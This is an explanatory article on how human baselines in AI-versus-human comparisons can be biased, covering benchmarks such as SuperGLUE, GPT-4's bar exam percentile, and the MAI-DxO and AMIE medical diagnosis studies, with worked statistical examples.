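# Statistical errors that make AI look better than the people it is compared with

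## What a comparison between people and AI has to specify

Researchers often judge an artificial intelligence (AI) system by giving it and a group of people the same task, such as reading X-rays, forecasting elections or fixing software, and reporting which did better. The people's measured performance is called the human baseline. Claims that AI has reached or passed "human level" depend on such baselines, and so do many decisions about which work to hand over to AI. A weak baseline makes the system look better by comparison. If the people in the study were beginners, or had two minutes for a job that normally takes an hour, part of the gap between the scores is an artifact, meaning that it comes from how researchers made the comparison and not from the abilities they compared.

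In a 2023 study of medical advice, Ayers and colleagues took 195 exchanges from r/AskDocs, a Reddit forum where physicians answer questions, and put the same questions to ChatGPT 3.5. Raters judged 78% of ChatGPT's answers to be good or very good, compared with 22% of the physicians'. Collins (2024), in *The human benchmark is typically unimpressive*, uses the study to argue that anyone who reads a claim that AI outperforms people should look first at the human benchmark. The physicians in this study were replying to strangers on a forum, so the result is good evidence about forum replies but much weaker evidence about what the same physicians would tell their own patients.

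### The parts of a comparison

Every comparison between people and AI involves the same choices, whether or not the researchers made them deliberately, and each choice can bias the result.

| Part | What the researchers should state | How it can tilt the result |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Whether AI is to replace a worker, help someone, or exceed everyone | A win over average workers passes for a win over the best |
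| People | Who they are, how many, and how they came to take part | Novices favour AI; a hand-picked champion favours people |
| Conditions | Time, tools, instructions, interface and pay | Taking away people's usual tools favours AI; giving tools only to people favours people |
| Attempts | How many tries each side gets and which one counts | Extra tries favour the side that has them |
| Cases and answer key | Where the cases come from and who decided the right answers | Cases that AI met in training favour AI; cases that need unstated background favour people |
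| Scoring | What earns credit and who grades | Credit for fluent prose can favour AI; graders with a dislike of AI favour people |
| Summary number | An average, a best score or a whole distribution | Some averages hide people's skill; a maximum over many people hides the ordinary performer |
| Inference | The people, tasks and settings that the conclusion covers | An exam result turns into a claim about a job |

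Elicitation is the effort to get the best performance out of a person or a model through instructions, tools, time and incentives. Researchers can easily spend weeks on elicitation for the model and an afternoon on it for the people.

Published comparisons often leave several of these cells blank. In *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance*, Cowley, Natter and colleagues (2022) examined a claim in Stanford's Artificial Intelligence Index Report that some language models outperform people on SuperGLUE, a set of language tests. They found little information on where the human scores came from; the missing details included the number of participants and how they were recruited. A claim in the same Index about image classification rested on one human annotator. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a reporting standard for tests of whether AI could assist chemical or biological attacks, McCaslin,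 Alaga and colleagues (2025) note that companies may report that a model is "above human average" without defining the humans. They ask for the sample and how it was recruited, the human scores, any differences between the human and AI tests, and how researchers elicited the human performance.

### The question comes first

An employer who wants to know whether AI can replace a worker needs to compare it with people who do that job now, using their normal tools. Someone who wants to know whether AI helps novices needs to compare novices who have AI with novices who don't, and the score of AI working alone is irrelevant. A claim that AI outperforms every person has to be tested against the best people available, and probably against teams of them.

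These questions can have opposite answers for the same system. In *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans*, Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026) argue that the field habitually tests AI alone against people alone and treats this as the only question worth asking. They cite work by Bansal and colleagues in which maximising an AI's solo accuracy could lower the human–AI team's performance, because people found the more complex model harder to predict. Kulveit and colleagues would keep solo tests, which self-driving cars need, but they argue that a solo test cannot show how much a person gains from working with the system.

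### Better than which human?

In an invented example, ten doctors each diagnose the same hundred cases. Their average accuracy is 75%, and the best of them reaches 88%. A majority vote of the ten gets 90% right, and the doctors' average rises to 84% when they use their usual reference software. An AI system that scores 82% beats the average doctor working without the software, but loses to the best doctor, the majority vote, and the average doctor using the software. All four comparisons are legitimate, and the phrase "better than doctors" does not specify which one a researcher made.

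Researchers who try to define human-level AI disagree about which people to compare it with. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) uses "a well-educated adult". In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues at Google DeepMind propose a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. An earlier Google DeepMind scale, which *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) reproduces, has thresholds at the 50th, 90th and 99th percentiles of *skilled* adults. The restriction to skilled adults matters because the median adult cannot read a mammogram, so a system could pass the median of all adults and still fall far below the median radiologist.

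Burnell and colleagues distinguish three easily confused claims: that a system beats the median of the sample, that it reaches the 99th percentile, and that it beats the sample's maximum. They note that the uncertainty around a maximum is hard to quantify. A maximum also depends on how many people took part. If researchers draw n people at random from a population, the best of them falls on average at the n/(n + 1) point of that population, which is the 67th percentile for two people and the 96th for 24. In *TasteVal* (2026), a test of skill at choosing AI experiments, researchers recruited 24 experts, had at least two attempt each task, and used the best human attempt on each task as the baseline. This is stricter than using an average, but on a task with only two attempts it is roughly the level of an expert in the upper third of the pool.

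A comparison with experts also has to specify how closely their specialties match the questions. *SFBench* (2026), a benchmark on the feasibility of scientific claims, reports that specialists are often very accurate within a narrow topic and only moderately accurate outside it, so it asked its experts to write claims that a colleague from the same sub-field could reasonably assess. If experts answer questions just outside their specialties, the baseline measures how well-educated generalists perform.

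Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, propose replacing the single human reference point with the share of the world's population that could succeed at tasks of a given difficulty. Such a scale can show that a model exceeds typical people but trails the best. Because nobody has tested the world's population, Romero and colleagues use a language model to extrapolate from the people who took the tests. They could check its estimates only against subgroups within the existing data.

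### Performance and competence

A low score may mean that the person or system lacks the ability, or that the test kept the ability from showing. *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) describes this distinction with two terms from linguistics and developmental psychology. Competence is what a mind or machine knows, and performance is what it does when prompted to show that knowledge.

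Removing an obstacle to performance can reveal a hidden ability or suggest that the ability is missing. When psychologists show infants a puppet show in which an object floats without support, the infants stare longer, as if surprised. They know something about gravity, but poor control of their hands hides this when they drop their toys. Chimpanzees do not learn to speak, perhaps because their vocal tracts cannot form the sounds, so researchers raised a chimpanzee named Nim Chimpsky with sign language. He learned some words and short phrases but never mastered the grammar, so a real gap in linguistic ability is the more likely explanation.

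Firestone's main concern is fairness to machines. Image-recognition networks labelled certain patterns of visual noise "crossword puzzle", an error that no person seemed likely to make. But the networks had to pick from a fixed list of labels. When Zhou and Firestone made people choose from such labels too, the people agreed with the networks more often than chance would predict. Other gaps remained even when people and networks had the same answers to choose from. Nine networks of the same general type performed at or near chance at judging whether two shapes were the same or different, a task people find trivial.

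The same reasoning applies to human scores. Cowley and colleagues warn that a task can produce artificially low human scores if it strains memory, tires participants or shows them small, blurry images on a poor screen. A flawed answer key can also lower human scores. In *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines*, Ying, Collins and colleagues (2025) gave 117 people questions from nine AI benchmarks and found that they agreed with the official answers only 69.7% of the time on average. On a test of recognising supportive remarks, agreement was 45%, below the 50% expected from guessing. A system that reproduced the key perfectly would score about 30 points higher than these people on average, and the gap would measure agreement with whoever wrote the key. Ying and colleagues deliberately chose subjective tasks such as moral judgement and humour, so the 69.7% average should not apply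 to arithmetic.

Burnell and colleagues ask for the same instructions, response format and tools on both sides. This is a sound default, but identical conditions can also mislead. In work that Firestone reviews, people's accuracy at recognising objects fell sharply once a cropped image shrank below a critical size, while networks' accuracy declined gradually. The researchers had selected the crops for people. When Funke and colleagues selected crops suited to the network, its accuracy fell just as sharply. Whether conditions should be identical or suited to each side depends on the question. For a claim about replacing a worker, the relevant conditions are those of the job, which may mean different tools for the person and the machine.

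### Random error and bias

A measured score differs from the true one because of random error and bias. Random error comes from chance differences in which people took part, which cases came up and how a model happened to answer on that run, and it shrinks as a study grows. Bias is error in a consistent direction, and a larger study doesn't reduce it. Higgins, Altman and Sterne (2017), in *Assessing risk of bias in included studies*, a chapter of the Cochrane Handbook for reviewers of medical research, explain that repeated studies scatter around the right answer if they have only random error, but are wrong on average if they are biased. Ranstam and Cook, in *Risk of bias*, give the example of a blood-pressure device that reads 4 mmHg too high. The average of a thousand readings from it is still 4 mmHg too high.

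A larger sample can make a false claim more convincing if it is drawn from the wrong group of people. Suppose experts would get 80% of a set of questions right, but the researchers recruit novices, who get 65%, and an AI system scores 72%. The usual margin of error for a proportion p from n independent answers is about 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). With 100 answers, the interval for the human score runs from 56% to 74%, and a careful researcher would call the comparison with AI inconclusive. With 10,000 answers, it runs from 64% to 66%, and AI appears to be clearly ahead of "people", although it is still eight points behind the experts.

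In 2021 an online survey run through Facebook collected about 250,000 responses a week on COVID-19 vaccination in the United States. *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (2021) found that by May the survey overestimated the share of adults with a first dose by 17 percentage points. A Census Bureau survey with about 75,000 responses a week overestimated it by 14 points.

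Some biases favour AI and others favour people. Higgins and colleagues stress that the same flaw may inflate an effect in one study and shrink it in another. Buckner's *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* describes a bias against AI called "anthropofabulation", the habit of judging machines against an inflated idea of what people can do. Finding a flaw in a study is therefore not enough to dismiss its result. For each choice in the table above, readers need to know which side it favours and by how many points. A three-point bias could explain all of a two-point lead, but not a twenty-point one. If the size of a bias is unknown, the best evidence comes from repeating the comparison with only that choice changed.

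### The basic measures

Much of the vocabulary comes from medicine, where a "reader" is a clinician who judges cases in a diagnostic study. Sensitivity is the share of diseased cases that a reader or a test calls positive, and specificity is the share of healthy cases that they call negative. *Graphical presentation of diagnostic information* (Whiting, Sterne and colleagues, 2008) illustrates both with a blood test for pancreatic cancer. The test was positive for 68 of 90 patients with the cancer, a sensitivity of 76%, and negative for 46 of 51 without it, a specificity of 90%.

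That pair of numbers is an operating point, and it depends on a threshold. Suppose a system gives suspicion scores of 80 and 40 to two diseased patients, and 50 and 10 to two healthy ones. If a score above 60 counts as positive, sensitivity is 50% and specificity 100%. If a score above 30 counts, sensitivity is 100% and specificity 50%. Only the threshold has changed, so the system is equally good at telling diseased patients from healthy ones in both cases.

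The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots all the operating points that one decision maker can reach by moving the threshold. The vertical axis shows sensitivity, and the horizontal axis shows the false-positive rate, which is 1 minus specificity. On the curve in the example, sensitivity is 50% at a false-positive rate of 0 and 100% at a false-positive rate of 50%.

The area under the curve, or AUC, condenses the curve into one number, from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect discrimination. The chest X-ray study *Bone Suppression Increases the Visibility of Invasive Pulmonary Aspergillosis in Chest Radiographs* explains that the AUC is the chance that a diseased case receives a more suspicious score than a healthy one. In the example, the system ranks three of the four diseased–healthy pairs correctly. In the fourth, it scores the diseased case 40 and the healthy one 50, so its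 AUC is 0.75. A reader who only answers yes or no produces a single point instead of a curve, and averaging the points of many such readers can make them look less skilled than they are.

The common measure for forecasts is the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it does not. Lower scores are better. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) notes that answering 50% every time gives a score of 0.25.

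*Two Heads Are Better Than One* (2026) states that a forecaster gets the lowest, and therefore best, expected Brier score by giving the true probability. If that probability is q and the forecast is p, the expected score is (p − q)² + q(1 − q). For an event with a 70% chance, the expected score is 0.21 for a forecast of 70% and 0.30 for a forecast of 100%. The second term, q(1 − q), depends only on the question, so a person and an AI system that answered different questions can have different Brier scores even if they are equally skilled.

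Uplift is how much better people perform with AI than similar people do without it. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) notes that some organisations use the word for any gain from AI access, the UK AI Safety Institute ties it to harmful tasks, and OpenAI has used it for changes between model versions. To address this, it proposes a template for uplift claims that specifies the people, the task, their access to AI, the outcome and how much it changed, the comparison, and the time period.

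The measured uplift from AI can depend on which tools the comparison group uses. Suppose 55 of 100 people complete a task with AI and a search engine, and 40 of 100 complete it with the search engine alone. The uplift from AI is 15 percentage points. If the comparison group had worked without the search engine and only 25 had succeeded, the apparent uplift would have been 30 points, but 15 of those (40 − 25) would have come from the search engine.

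## Choosing the people: crowdworkers, volunteers and experts

By 2021, AI systems had exceeded the published human scores on several well-known tests of English. Most of the people tested were crowdworkers, who do small online tasks for money, and their pay, training and instructions varied widely between tests.

### How the language benchmarks got their human scores

SQuAD (2016) is a set of reading-comprehension questions about Wikipedia articles. GLUE (2018) is a collection of language tasks, and SuperGLUE (2019) is its harder successor. All three had public leaderboards that ranked AI systems alongside a human score. By 2023 the human score had fallen to 8th place on SuperGLUE, 23rd on GLUE and 30th on SQuAD 2.0, a version that includes unanswerable questions. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues, 2023) traced where the human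 scores came from. The table shows its findings for five of SuperGLUE's ten tasks, with scores out of 100.

| Task | People behind the human score | Share of test items they answered | Pay per hour | Human score | Best AI score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WiC: does a word have the same sense in two sentences? | Four annotators with 100 items each; average of their scores | 21% | Not given | 80.0 | 77.7 |
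| MultiRC: which answers to a question about a paragraph are right? | Four native speakers; majority vote | 100% | Not given | 81.8 | 89.6 |
| RTE: does one sentence follow from another? | Five annotators per item, after a qualifying test; majority vote | 17% | $17 | 93.6 | 96.0 |
| ReCoRD: reading comprehension that needs common sense | 2,257 crowdworkers | 100% | $3.60 | 91.7 | 96.4 |
| BoolQ: yes-or-no questions about a passage | Five crowdworkers per item, all at or above the median in training; majority vote | 3% | $23.75 | 89.0 | 92.4 |

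On BoolQ, the AI systems answered 3,245 test questions and people answered 100 of them. The margin of error around people's score of 89% is therefore about six points either way, so the best system's lead of 3.4 points could be due to chance in which questions they were given. People answered every item on only three of the ten tasks.

Some of the human scores in the table measure individuals, and others measure the majority vote of a small group. If five people each get 80% of items right and make their mistakes independently, their majority vote is right 94% of the time. Real gains are smaller, because people tend to get the same confusing items wrong. WiC's human score is an average of individuals, so it would probably have been higher under the voting rule that BoolQ and RTE used. For the first version of SQuAD, the researchers marked one crowdworker's answer to each question against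 the answers of the others. Declerck and colleagues think this underestimates people. Two good readers can highlight slightly different words, which lowers the human score. The best systems beat the human score by 8.3 points on that version and by 4.1 points on SQuAD 2.0, for which the researchers took a majority vote, though the questions had changed too.

Declerck and colleagues also suspect that low pay reduced the human score on ReCoRD, where the best AI system led by 4.7 points. Results on the other tasks are loosely consistent with this. On the six that paid $23.75 an hour, the best AI system led on three, by at most 3.4 points, and people led on the other three. But the tasks also differ in difficulty and instructions, so only a trial of the same task at two rates of pay could isolate the effect of pay.

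Some of the human shortfall came from the answer keys. Declerck and colleagues gave six WiC items to 25 participants at a language-technology conference, and the majority disagreed with the official answer on three. When Nangia and Bowman kept only the GLUE items on which all five annotators agreed, the comparison shifted by more than three points in people's favour.

Ambiguous items can even produce an AI score that no individual could match. Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, point out that people report their own reading of a sentence, while a system can learn from the training examples which reading most annotators choose. Suppose that everyone agrees on 80% of the items and splits 60–40 on the rest, and that the answer key records the majority's reading. A typical person then scores 92% (80 + 0.6 × 20), while a system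 that always predicts the majority's reading scores 100%, without necessarily understanding any sentence better. The 20% is realistic, since Bowman and Dahl cite a finding that about a fifth of the examples in several RTE-type datasets were significantly ambiguous.

The benchmarks soon stopped being useful for measuring progress. SuperGLUE's organisers rejected most of the tasks that researchers submitted in 2019 because BERT, a language model from Google, already matched or beat a majority vote of crowdworkers on them. By 2021, Bowman and Dahl considered the eight main tasks that remained "effectively saturated". Yet high-scoring systems could still fail simple tests of the skills that the benchmarks were supposed to measure. Some researchers responded by collecting only questions that fooled a current model, which keeps scores low. Bowman and Dahl object that this rewards new models for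 making different mistakes as much as for making fewer. Declerck and colleagues concluded in 2023 that the evidence could show neither that language models were superhuman nor that people were still better. That evidence has little bearing on the much stronger models that followed.

### Percentiles depend on who else took the test

When OpenAI launched GPT-4 in March 2023, it reported that the model had scored around the top 10% of test takers on a simulated version of the Uniform Bar Exam, which many US states use to license lawyers. A percentile depends on which candidates the researchers count, even when thousands of real candidates supply the comparison. *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance* (Martínez, 2024) compares the reported score of 298 out of 400 with four groups of candidates.

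| GPT-4 compared with | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Essays |
|---|---|---|---|
| February candidates | About 90th percentile | 95th | 69th |
| July candidates | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| First-time candidates | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| First-time candidates who passed | 45th | 69th | 15th |

OpenAI did not document how it calculated GPT-4's top-10% figure, and the examiners publish no official percentiles, but the figure matches a chart for the February 2019 sitting in Illinois. Most people who sit the exam in February have already failed it in July. In Illinois in February 2021, for example, there were 426 repeat candidates and 284 first-timers. The median February candidate scored about 264 on the exam's scale, compared with 282 in July. About 23% of the July group are also repeat candidates, so GPT-4's percentile drops again when it is compared only with first-timers.

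The last row follows from Martínez's model of first-time scores, a normal distribution with a mean of 287.6. In this model, 31% of candidates fall below 270, the most common pass mark, and 62% fall below GPT-4's score. Among those who passed, the share below GPT-4 is therefore (62 − 31)/(100 − 31), or 45%. The paper's abstract instead gives the 48th percentile, which is the value for a score of 300 in its detailed results.

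The right row to use depends on the claim. According to the New York State Bar Association's *Why ChatGPT-4's Score on the Bar Exam May Not Be So Impressive*, Martínez considers first-time candidates the most accurate comparison in general, and those who passed the right comparison for a claim about actual lawyers. Those who passed are mostly new lawyers, so the last row is not evidence about experienced ones.

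The exact figures are less certain than the ranking of the groups. The February and July rows use charts from an Illinois exam that was similar to the Uniform Bar Exam but not identical, and the other two rows depend on the normal model. VnExpress' *Stellar or so-so?* reports that the researchers who first scored GPT-4 rejected the 68th-percentile conclusion. The essay column is the weakest, because those researchers graded GPT-4's essays against sample good answers and did not report using a formal scoring guide. When Martínez repeated the multiple-choice test, GPT-4 got 75.6% correct, compared with the original 75.7%. The score also depended on the prompt. GPT-4 got 70.9% with a bare instruction and 79.5% with a carefully built prompt, which moved it from the 64th to the 87th percentile of first-timers. This 23-point shift is almost as large as the 26 points between the February candidates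 and those who passed.

The reference group matters most for scores in the middle of the range. In Martínez's estimates, a score of 300 is at the 90th percentile of February candidates but the 48th of those who passed. A score of 350 is above the 99th percentile of February candidates and at the 94th of those who passed. A system with that score beats nearly everyone in both groups, so excluding repeat candidates would barely change its percentile.

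### Scores borrowed from other studies

Bar candidates at least sat much the same exam as GPT-4. Many comparisons use a historical comparator, which is a human result from an earlier study. Reusing an earlier result saves money, but the participants in that study may have done a different task from the AI.

In *CogArena*, Fernandez, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had AI agents complete ten psychology experiments in a web browser. No people have taken these versions of the experiments, but the researchers document unusually well how they borrowed human results from the original studies. Of the 31 human baselines for accuracy, they computed 24 from data the original studies had released, derived three from published statistics and set the other four themselves. Two of those four are for how often a participant runs out of time, which no agent could do because the researchers had switched off the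 deadlines for agents.

Each measure gets a score of Φ((x − μ)/σ), where x is the agent's result, μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the human results, and Φ gives the share of a standard normal distribution below a value. A score of 0.5 means the agent matched the average participant. Suppose people averaged 80% in the original study, with a standard deviation of 10 points, and an agent gets 85%. Its score is Φ(0.5), or 0.69. But if the new version of the task is easier and people would have averaged 90% on it, the agent is below average and its score should have been Φ(−0.5), or 0.31.

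Fernandez and colleagues think a similar problem affects their test of visual memory. People in the original study had to recognise photographs, while the agents saw computer-generated combinations of shape, colour, pattern and orientation, which are probably easier to tell apart. People would then do better on the new version than the borrowed baseline suggests, so using that baseline would make the agents look better by comparison. Even so, no agent recognised earlier images at a rate clearly above chance in any of the 25 sessions that produced enough data, and the baseline can't explain that failure because its bias favours the agents.

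A borrowed baseline is safer when researchers match the conditions closely. For a memory test with lists of 16 word pairs, Fernandez and colleagues used only the 29 of 116 people in the original data who had studied lists of that length. They still make no claim about how agents compare with people on their platform, and they say their first priority is to collect human data there.

### Publishing no human score

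In *Evaluating AI Agents on Constructing Financial Spreadsheets Beyond Simple Verifiability*, Poeltl, Yen and colleagues (2026) chose not to include a human baseline. Their benchmark, MBABench-2.0, tests AI agents on building financial spreadsheets from scratch and grades each spreadsheet on 105 to 126 criteria, depending on the task. The best agent passed 16% of the 101 tasks.

They give three reasons for not measuring a human baseline. The pass mark reflects what the work requires, not how often people meet it. A human pass rate would vary with the modellers' experience, the time they had and whether a colleague reviewed their work, and none of these has a standard setting. A reliable baseline would also be expensive, because it would need several qualified modellers for each task, and the longest task would take one of them an estimated 33 hours. They instead publish a difficulty level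 and an estimated human working time for every task.

Readers will compare the 16% with something anyway, and many will probably imagine a professional who nearly always passes. Poeltl and colleagues describe the result as a "substantial gap" in capability. But under the strict pass rule, a single wrong answer fails the workbook, on tasks with as many as 130 questions, and a workbook with perfect numbers still fails if it breaks more than a few of the other rules. A busy analyst's first draft might well fail too. The best agent would be close to professionals who pass 20% of the time but far behind professionals who pass 90% of the time. Without a measurement, readers use their own guess as the baseline, and a guess has no sample, conditions or margin of error to check. In this case, a wrong guess would more likely make AI look worse than better.

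McCaslin and colleagues, whose reporting standard covers chemical and biological tests, accept that a human baseline is sometimes missing, but they ask developers to explain why and to supply another point of comparison. They expect most good explanations to be that a baseline is infeasible, for instance because of cost, or uninformative. Cost is a fair defence of MBABench-2.0. The lack of a canonical setting is a weaker one, because every human baseline depends on choices about the setting, and researchers can state the ones they made. The published time estimates already assume a modeller with at least three years of experience, but they cover only how long the work takes, not how often people get it right. Testing three such modellers on a random sample of 15 tasks, and reporting the agents' scores on the same 15, would cost far less than a full baseline and be much more informative than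 a guess.

### Practical rules

Researchers should name the population before they recruit anyone. *AwarenessBench* (2026), a test of cognitive abilities in language models, recruited separate groups of 12 high-school students, 12 PhD students and 12 IT engineers. These groups are small, but a reader can at least tell whom a model has beaten. How researchers recruit people also matters. Volunteers may be unusually keen on the subject, and McCaslin and colleagues ask developers to disclose it if, for example, all the experts came from one research group.

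Researchers who claim to compare AI with experts should check that their participants have the relevant skill. *SciPredict* (2026), which asks for predictions of how scientific experiments will turn out, matched each person's specialty to the questions, and 74.4% of its human participants had doctorates. *TasteVal* paid each of its experts to study the field for 4 to 16 hours before starting. Researchers should screen people on separate practice items, as SuperGLUE did, because dropping those who did badly on the test itself also removes people who were merely unlucky, which inflates the human score.

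It has also become harder to be sure that human scores come from people working without AI. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) let 420 online participants use AI tools as long as they did not rely on them exclusively, so the human results partly measure people working with AI. Where researchers forbid AI, attention checks give limited protection. Fernandez and colleagues warn that AI agents can now sign up for online studies and pass these checks.

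Pay should make careful work worthwhile, ideally with a bonus for good results. *AwarenessBench* participants received $70 if their answers passed quality checks, or at least $14 an hour for a test of at most five hours. McCaslin and colleagues note that in safety testing, a poorly motivated human sample sets the baseline too low and can make a model look more dangerous than it is.

The AI and the people should answer the same items. For *GAIN* (2026), a test of workplace decisions, seven crowdworkers judged every one of the 1,200 scenarios. They got the same instructions as the models, except for the response format. If that costs too much, researchers can give people a random subset of the items and report the AI's score on that subset next to its full score.

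Researchers who report an average human score should also report the spread of individual scores, the best score and the number of people who took part. Burnell and colleagues suggest reporting the share of people whom the system outperforms. Declerck and colleagues want researchers to publish each person's answers, so that readers who doubt the choice of a majority vote can calculate an average instead, or vice versa.

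## Setting the time, tools and interface

A study that recruits the right people can still measure them badly if it gives them less time, fewer tools or a less familiar interface than they have at work. Microsoft and Google have each compared an AI system with physicians under conditions unlike those in a normal clinic. Both companies published enough detail to show which conditions could have changed the results.

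### MAI-DxO: hard cases without reference books

In June 2025 Microsoft announced that its diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, had correctly diagnosed up to 85% of a series of difficult published cases. This was more than four times the rate of a group of experienced physicians, according to King and Nori (2025) in *The Path to Medical Superintelligence*. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) describes the test.

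"Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models" turned 304 cases from the New England Journal of Medicine into interactive exercises. Each one begins with two or three sentences about a patient. A physician or an AI system then asks questions and orders tests, and a language model with access to the full case file reveals only the findings requested. If the file has no result for a test, the model generates a plausible one, because a reply of "not available" would hint that the test was the wrong one to order. Another language model compares the final diagnosis with the published one and accepts it if the patient's care would be largely the same.

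MAI-DxO has a single language model play a panel of five doctors. One argues against the leading diagnosis, and another objects to expensive tests. In the table, the underlying model is OpenAI's o3.

| Who made the diagnosis | Cases | Correct | Average cost per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 physicians, average | 56 newest | 19.9% | $2,963 |
| Best physician | 56 newest | 41% | Not given |
| GPT-4o alone | All 304 | 49.3% | $2,745 |
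| o3 alone | All 304 | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| MAI-DxO with a budget | All 304 | 79.9% | About $2,400 |
| MAI-DxO without a budget | All 304 | 81.9% | $4,735 |
| MAI-DxO, several runs combined | All 304 | 85.5% | $7,184 |

Of the 21 physicians, 17 worked in primary care and four were hospital generalists. Their median experience was 12 years. Nori and colleagues told them not to use search engines, language models or any other outside source, and gave two reasons. The cases are online, so a physician could have looked up the answer. Some search engines also show AI-written summaries, so the scores of physicians who used them would partly have reflected the AI's ability. King and Nori add that the physicians worked without colleagues or textbooks, to allow a fair comparison with "raw human performance".

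The risk of leaked answers was real, but the ban also kept the physicians from looking up ordinary medical information. They could have used an offline medical library that left out the journal's case reports. The ban also puts physicians at a greater disadvantage than a language model, because the model can still draw on the great deal of medical writing it absorbed in training, while a doctor who half remembers a rare disease would normally look it up.

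The physicians had no time limit. But Nori and colleagues asked them to complete as many cases as possible during the study period and did not tell them whether their diagnoses were right, which rewards speed more than care. On average, the physicians spent 11.8 minutes on a case, asked 6.6 questions and ordered 7.2 tests. King and Nori note that such cases often take several specialists to solve. Physicians who spent more on tests tended to be more accurate, so some may have stopped too early, although better diagnosticians may also just order more tests.

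Nobody measured how many more cases the physicians would have solved with extra time and tools such as reference books. To match MAI-DxO's 79.9%, they would have had to solve about 60 of the 80 cases they missed in every 100, and the best physician would have had to solve 39 of 59. Gains that large seem unlikely for generalists facing rare diseases, so MAI-DxO would probably have kept a large lead. GPT-4o's eight-point lead over the best physician is much less secure. If that physician completed 36 cases, the average number, the margin of error on the physician's 41% score is about 16 points either way, and a good reference book might also have closed the gap.

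King and Nori write that the physicians worked "on the same tasks" as the AI, but the physicians saw only the 56 newest cases. This mismatch probably did not help the AI, because Nori and colleagues found that the AI systems tended to do better on those 56 cases than on the full set. Most of the 56 also appeared after the models' training data ended, so memorised answers are unlikely to explain the scores.

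Nori and colleagues also ask whether such a system should be compared with an individual physician or with a whole hospital team of generalists and specialists. They recruited only generalists because the cases range across so many specialties, and they concede that generalists would often refer such patients to a specialist. The result is most relevant to a place where one generalist has no colleagues to consult. For a large hospital, the relevant baseline is a team, which this study did not test. The hospital's original success with these patients can't serve as that baseline, because the journal's cases come with a diagnosis that somebody eventually reached.

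Working as a panel accounts for little of MAI-DxO's lead over individuals. o3 alone scored 78.6%, and the panel without a budget added only about three points. The panel's main benefit was to cut the cost of testing. The 85.5% figure combines several runs, so it also depends on extra attempts.

The study is good evidence that the system outperforms an unaided generalist on hard cases. It doesn't show how specialists would do or how much a physician would gain from using the system. Because every patient in the series was ill, it also doesn't show how often the system would diagnose a disease in a healthy person.

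### AMIE: physicians on a text chat

*Towards conversational diagnostic artificial intelligence* (Tu, Schaekermann and colleagues, Nature, 2025) tested AMIE, Google's language model system for medical conversations, on 159 cases played by actors. For each case, an actor had two text chat consultations in random order, one with AMIE and one with one of 20 primary care physicians. Nobody told the actors which was which, and each consultation had a 20-minute limit. Afterwards AMIE and the physician each submitted a ranked list of possible diagnoses and a plan for the patient. Specialists rated AMIE higher on 30 of 32 measures, and the actors rated it higher on 25 of 26.

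Physicians usually question patients in person, by telephone or by video, and few use live text chat. The 20 physicians had two practice sessions, while each round of AMIE's training included 11,686 simulated chat consultations. Tu and colleagues accept that the physicians might have done better with proper training, and that losing voice and body language may have been unfair to them. They chose text chat because most people use language models that way. It also kept the actors from knowing whether a physician or AMIE was typing.

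The interface probably affected some measures more than others. Most of the ratings concerned empathy and communication, where physicians are at a considerable disadvantage if they can't use tone of voice or facial expression. AMIE also wrote longer replies, which some raters may favor. Diagnosis should suffer less, as long as the physician still learns the relevant facts.

Tu and colleagues tested whether the physicians had gathered enough information for an accurate diagnosis. They gave AMIE the transcripts of the physicians' consultations and had it list possible diagnoses for each. These lists were about as accurate as the ones AMIE made from its own consultations, with no statistically significant difference. The actors also said about as many words to the physicians as to AMIE, and both usually had enough information for an accurate list within the first ten turns. AMIE apparently made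 better use of the answers, even though the physicians had also asked good questions.

This test is an ablation, in which researchers remove or swap one part of a system to see what it contributed. The result suggests that the physicians gathered no less information by chat than AMIE did. It can't show how much more they would have learned face to face, because both sets of transcripts lack anything they would have seen or heard in person. It also doesn't rule out that typing under a time limit left them less attention for thinking. The reverse swap, in which physicians read AMIE's transcripts at leisure and then diagnose, would help answer that. If they diagnosed much better than they did after their own chats, the effort of chatting would be a likely cause.

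### List length and top-k accuracy

List length may also have biased the diagnosis results. Tu and colleagues measured top-k accuracy, which is the share of cases in which the correct diagnosis is among the first k on the list. Each list had to contain three to ten diagnoses. AMIE always gave ten, while the physicians gave 5.36 on average.

A longer list has more chances to include the right answer. Suppose a physician and an AI system rank diagnoses equally well. Both would put the correct one first in 50% of cases, in places two to five in another 25%, and in places six to ten in another 10%, but the physician stops after five.

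| Measure | Physician (five diagnoses) | AI (ten diagnoses) |
|---|---|---|
| Top-1 accuracy | 50% | 50% |
| Top-5 accuracy | 75% | 75% |
| Top-10 accuracy | 75% | 85% |

The AI's ten-point lead in top-10 accuracy is an artifact of list length. List length doesn't affect top-1 accuracy, because both sides have exactly one first choice. In the AMIE study, it didn't affect top-2 or top-3 accuracy either, because everyone listed at least three diagnoses.

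AMIE led at every value of k, including top-1. When specialists judged whether a diagnosis matched the right answer, the top-1 lead had a P value of 0.0017, so a gap this large would be very rare if AMIE and the physicians were equally accurate. According to the study's *Peer Review File*, a referee raised the problem of list length, and Tu and colleagues responded by shortening AMIE's list in each case to the length of the physician's. AMIE's accuracy barely changed and its lead remained significant at every k, so list length does not explain the result, although it was a sound objection to the design.

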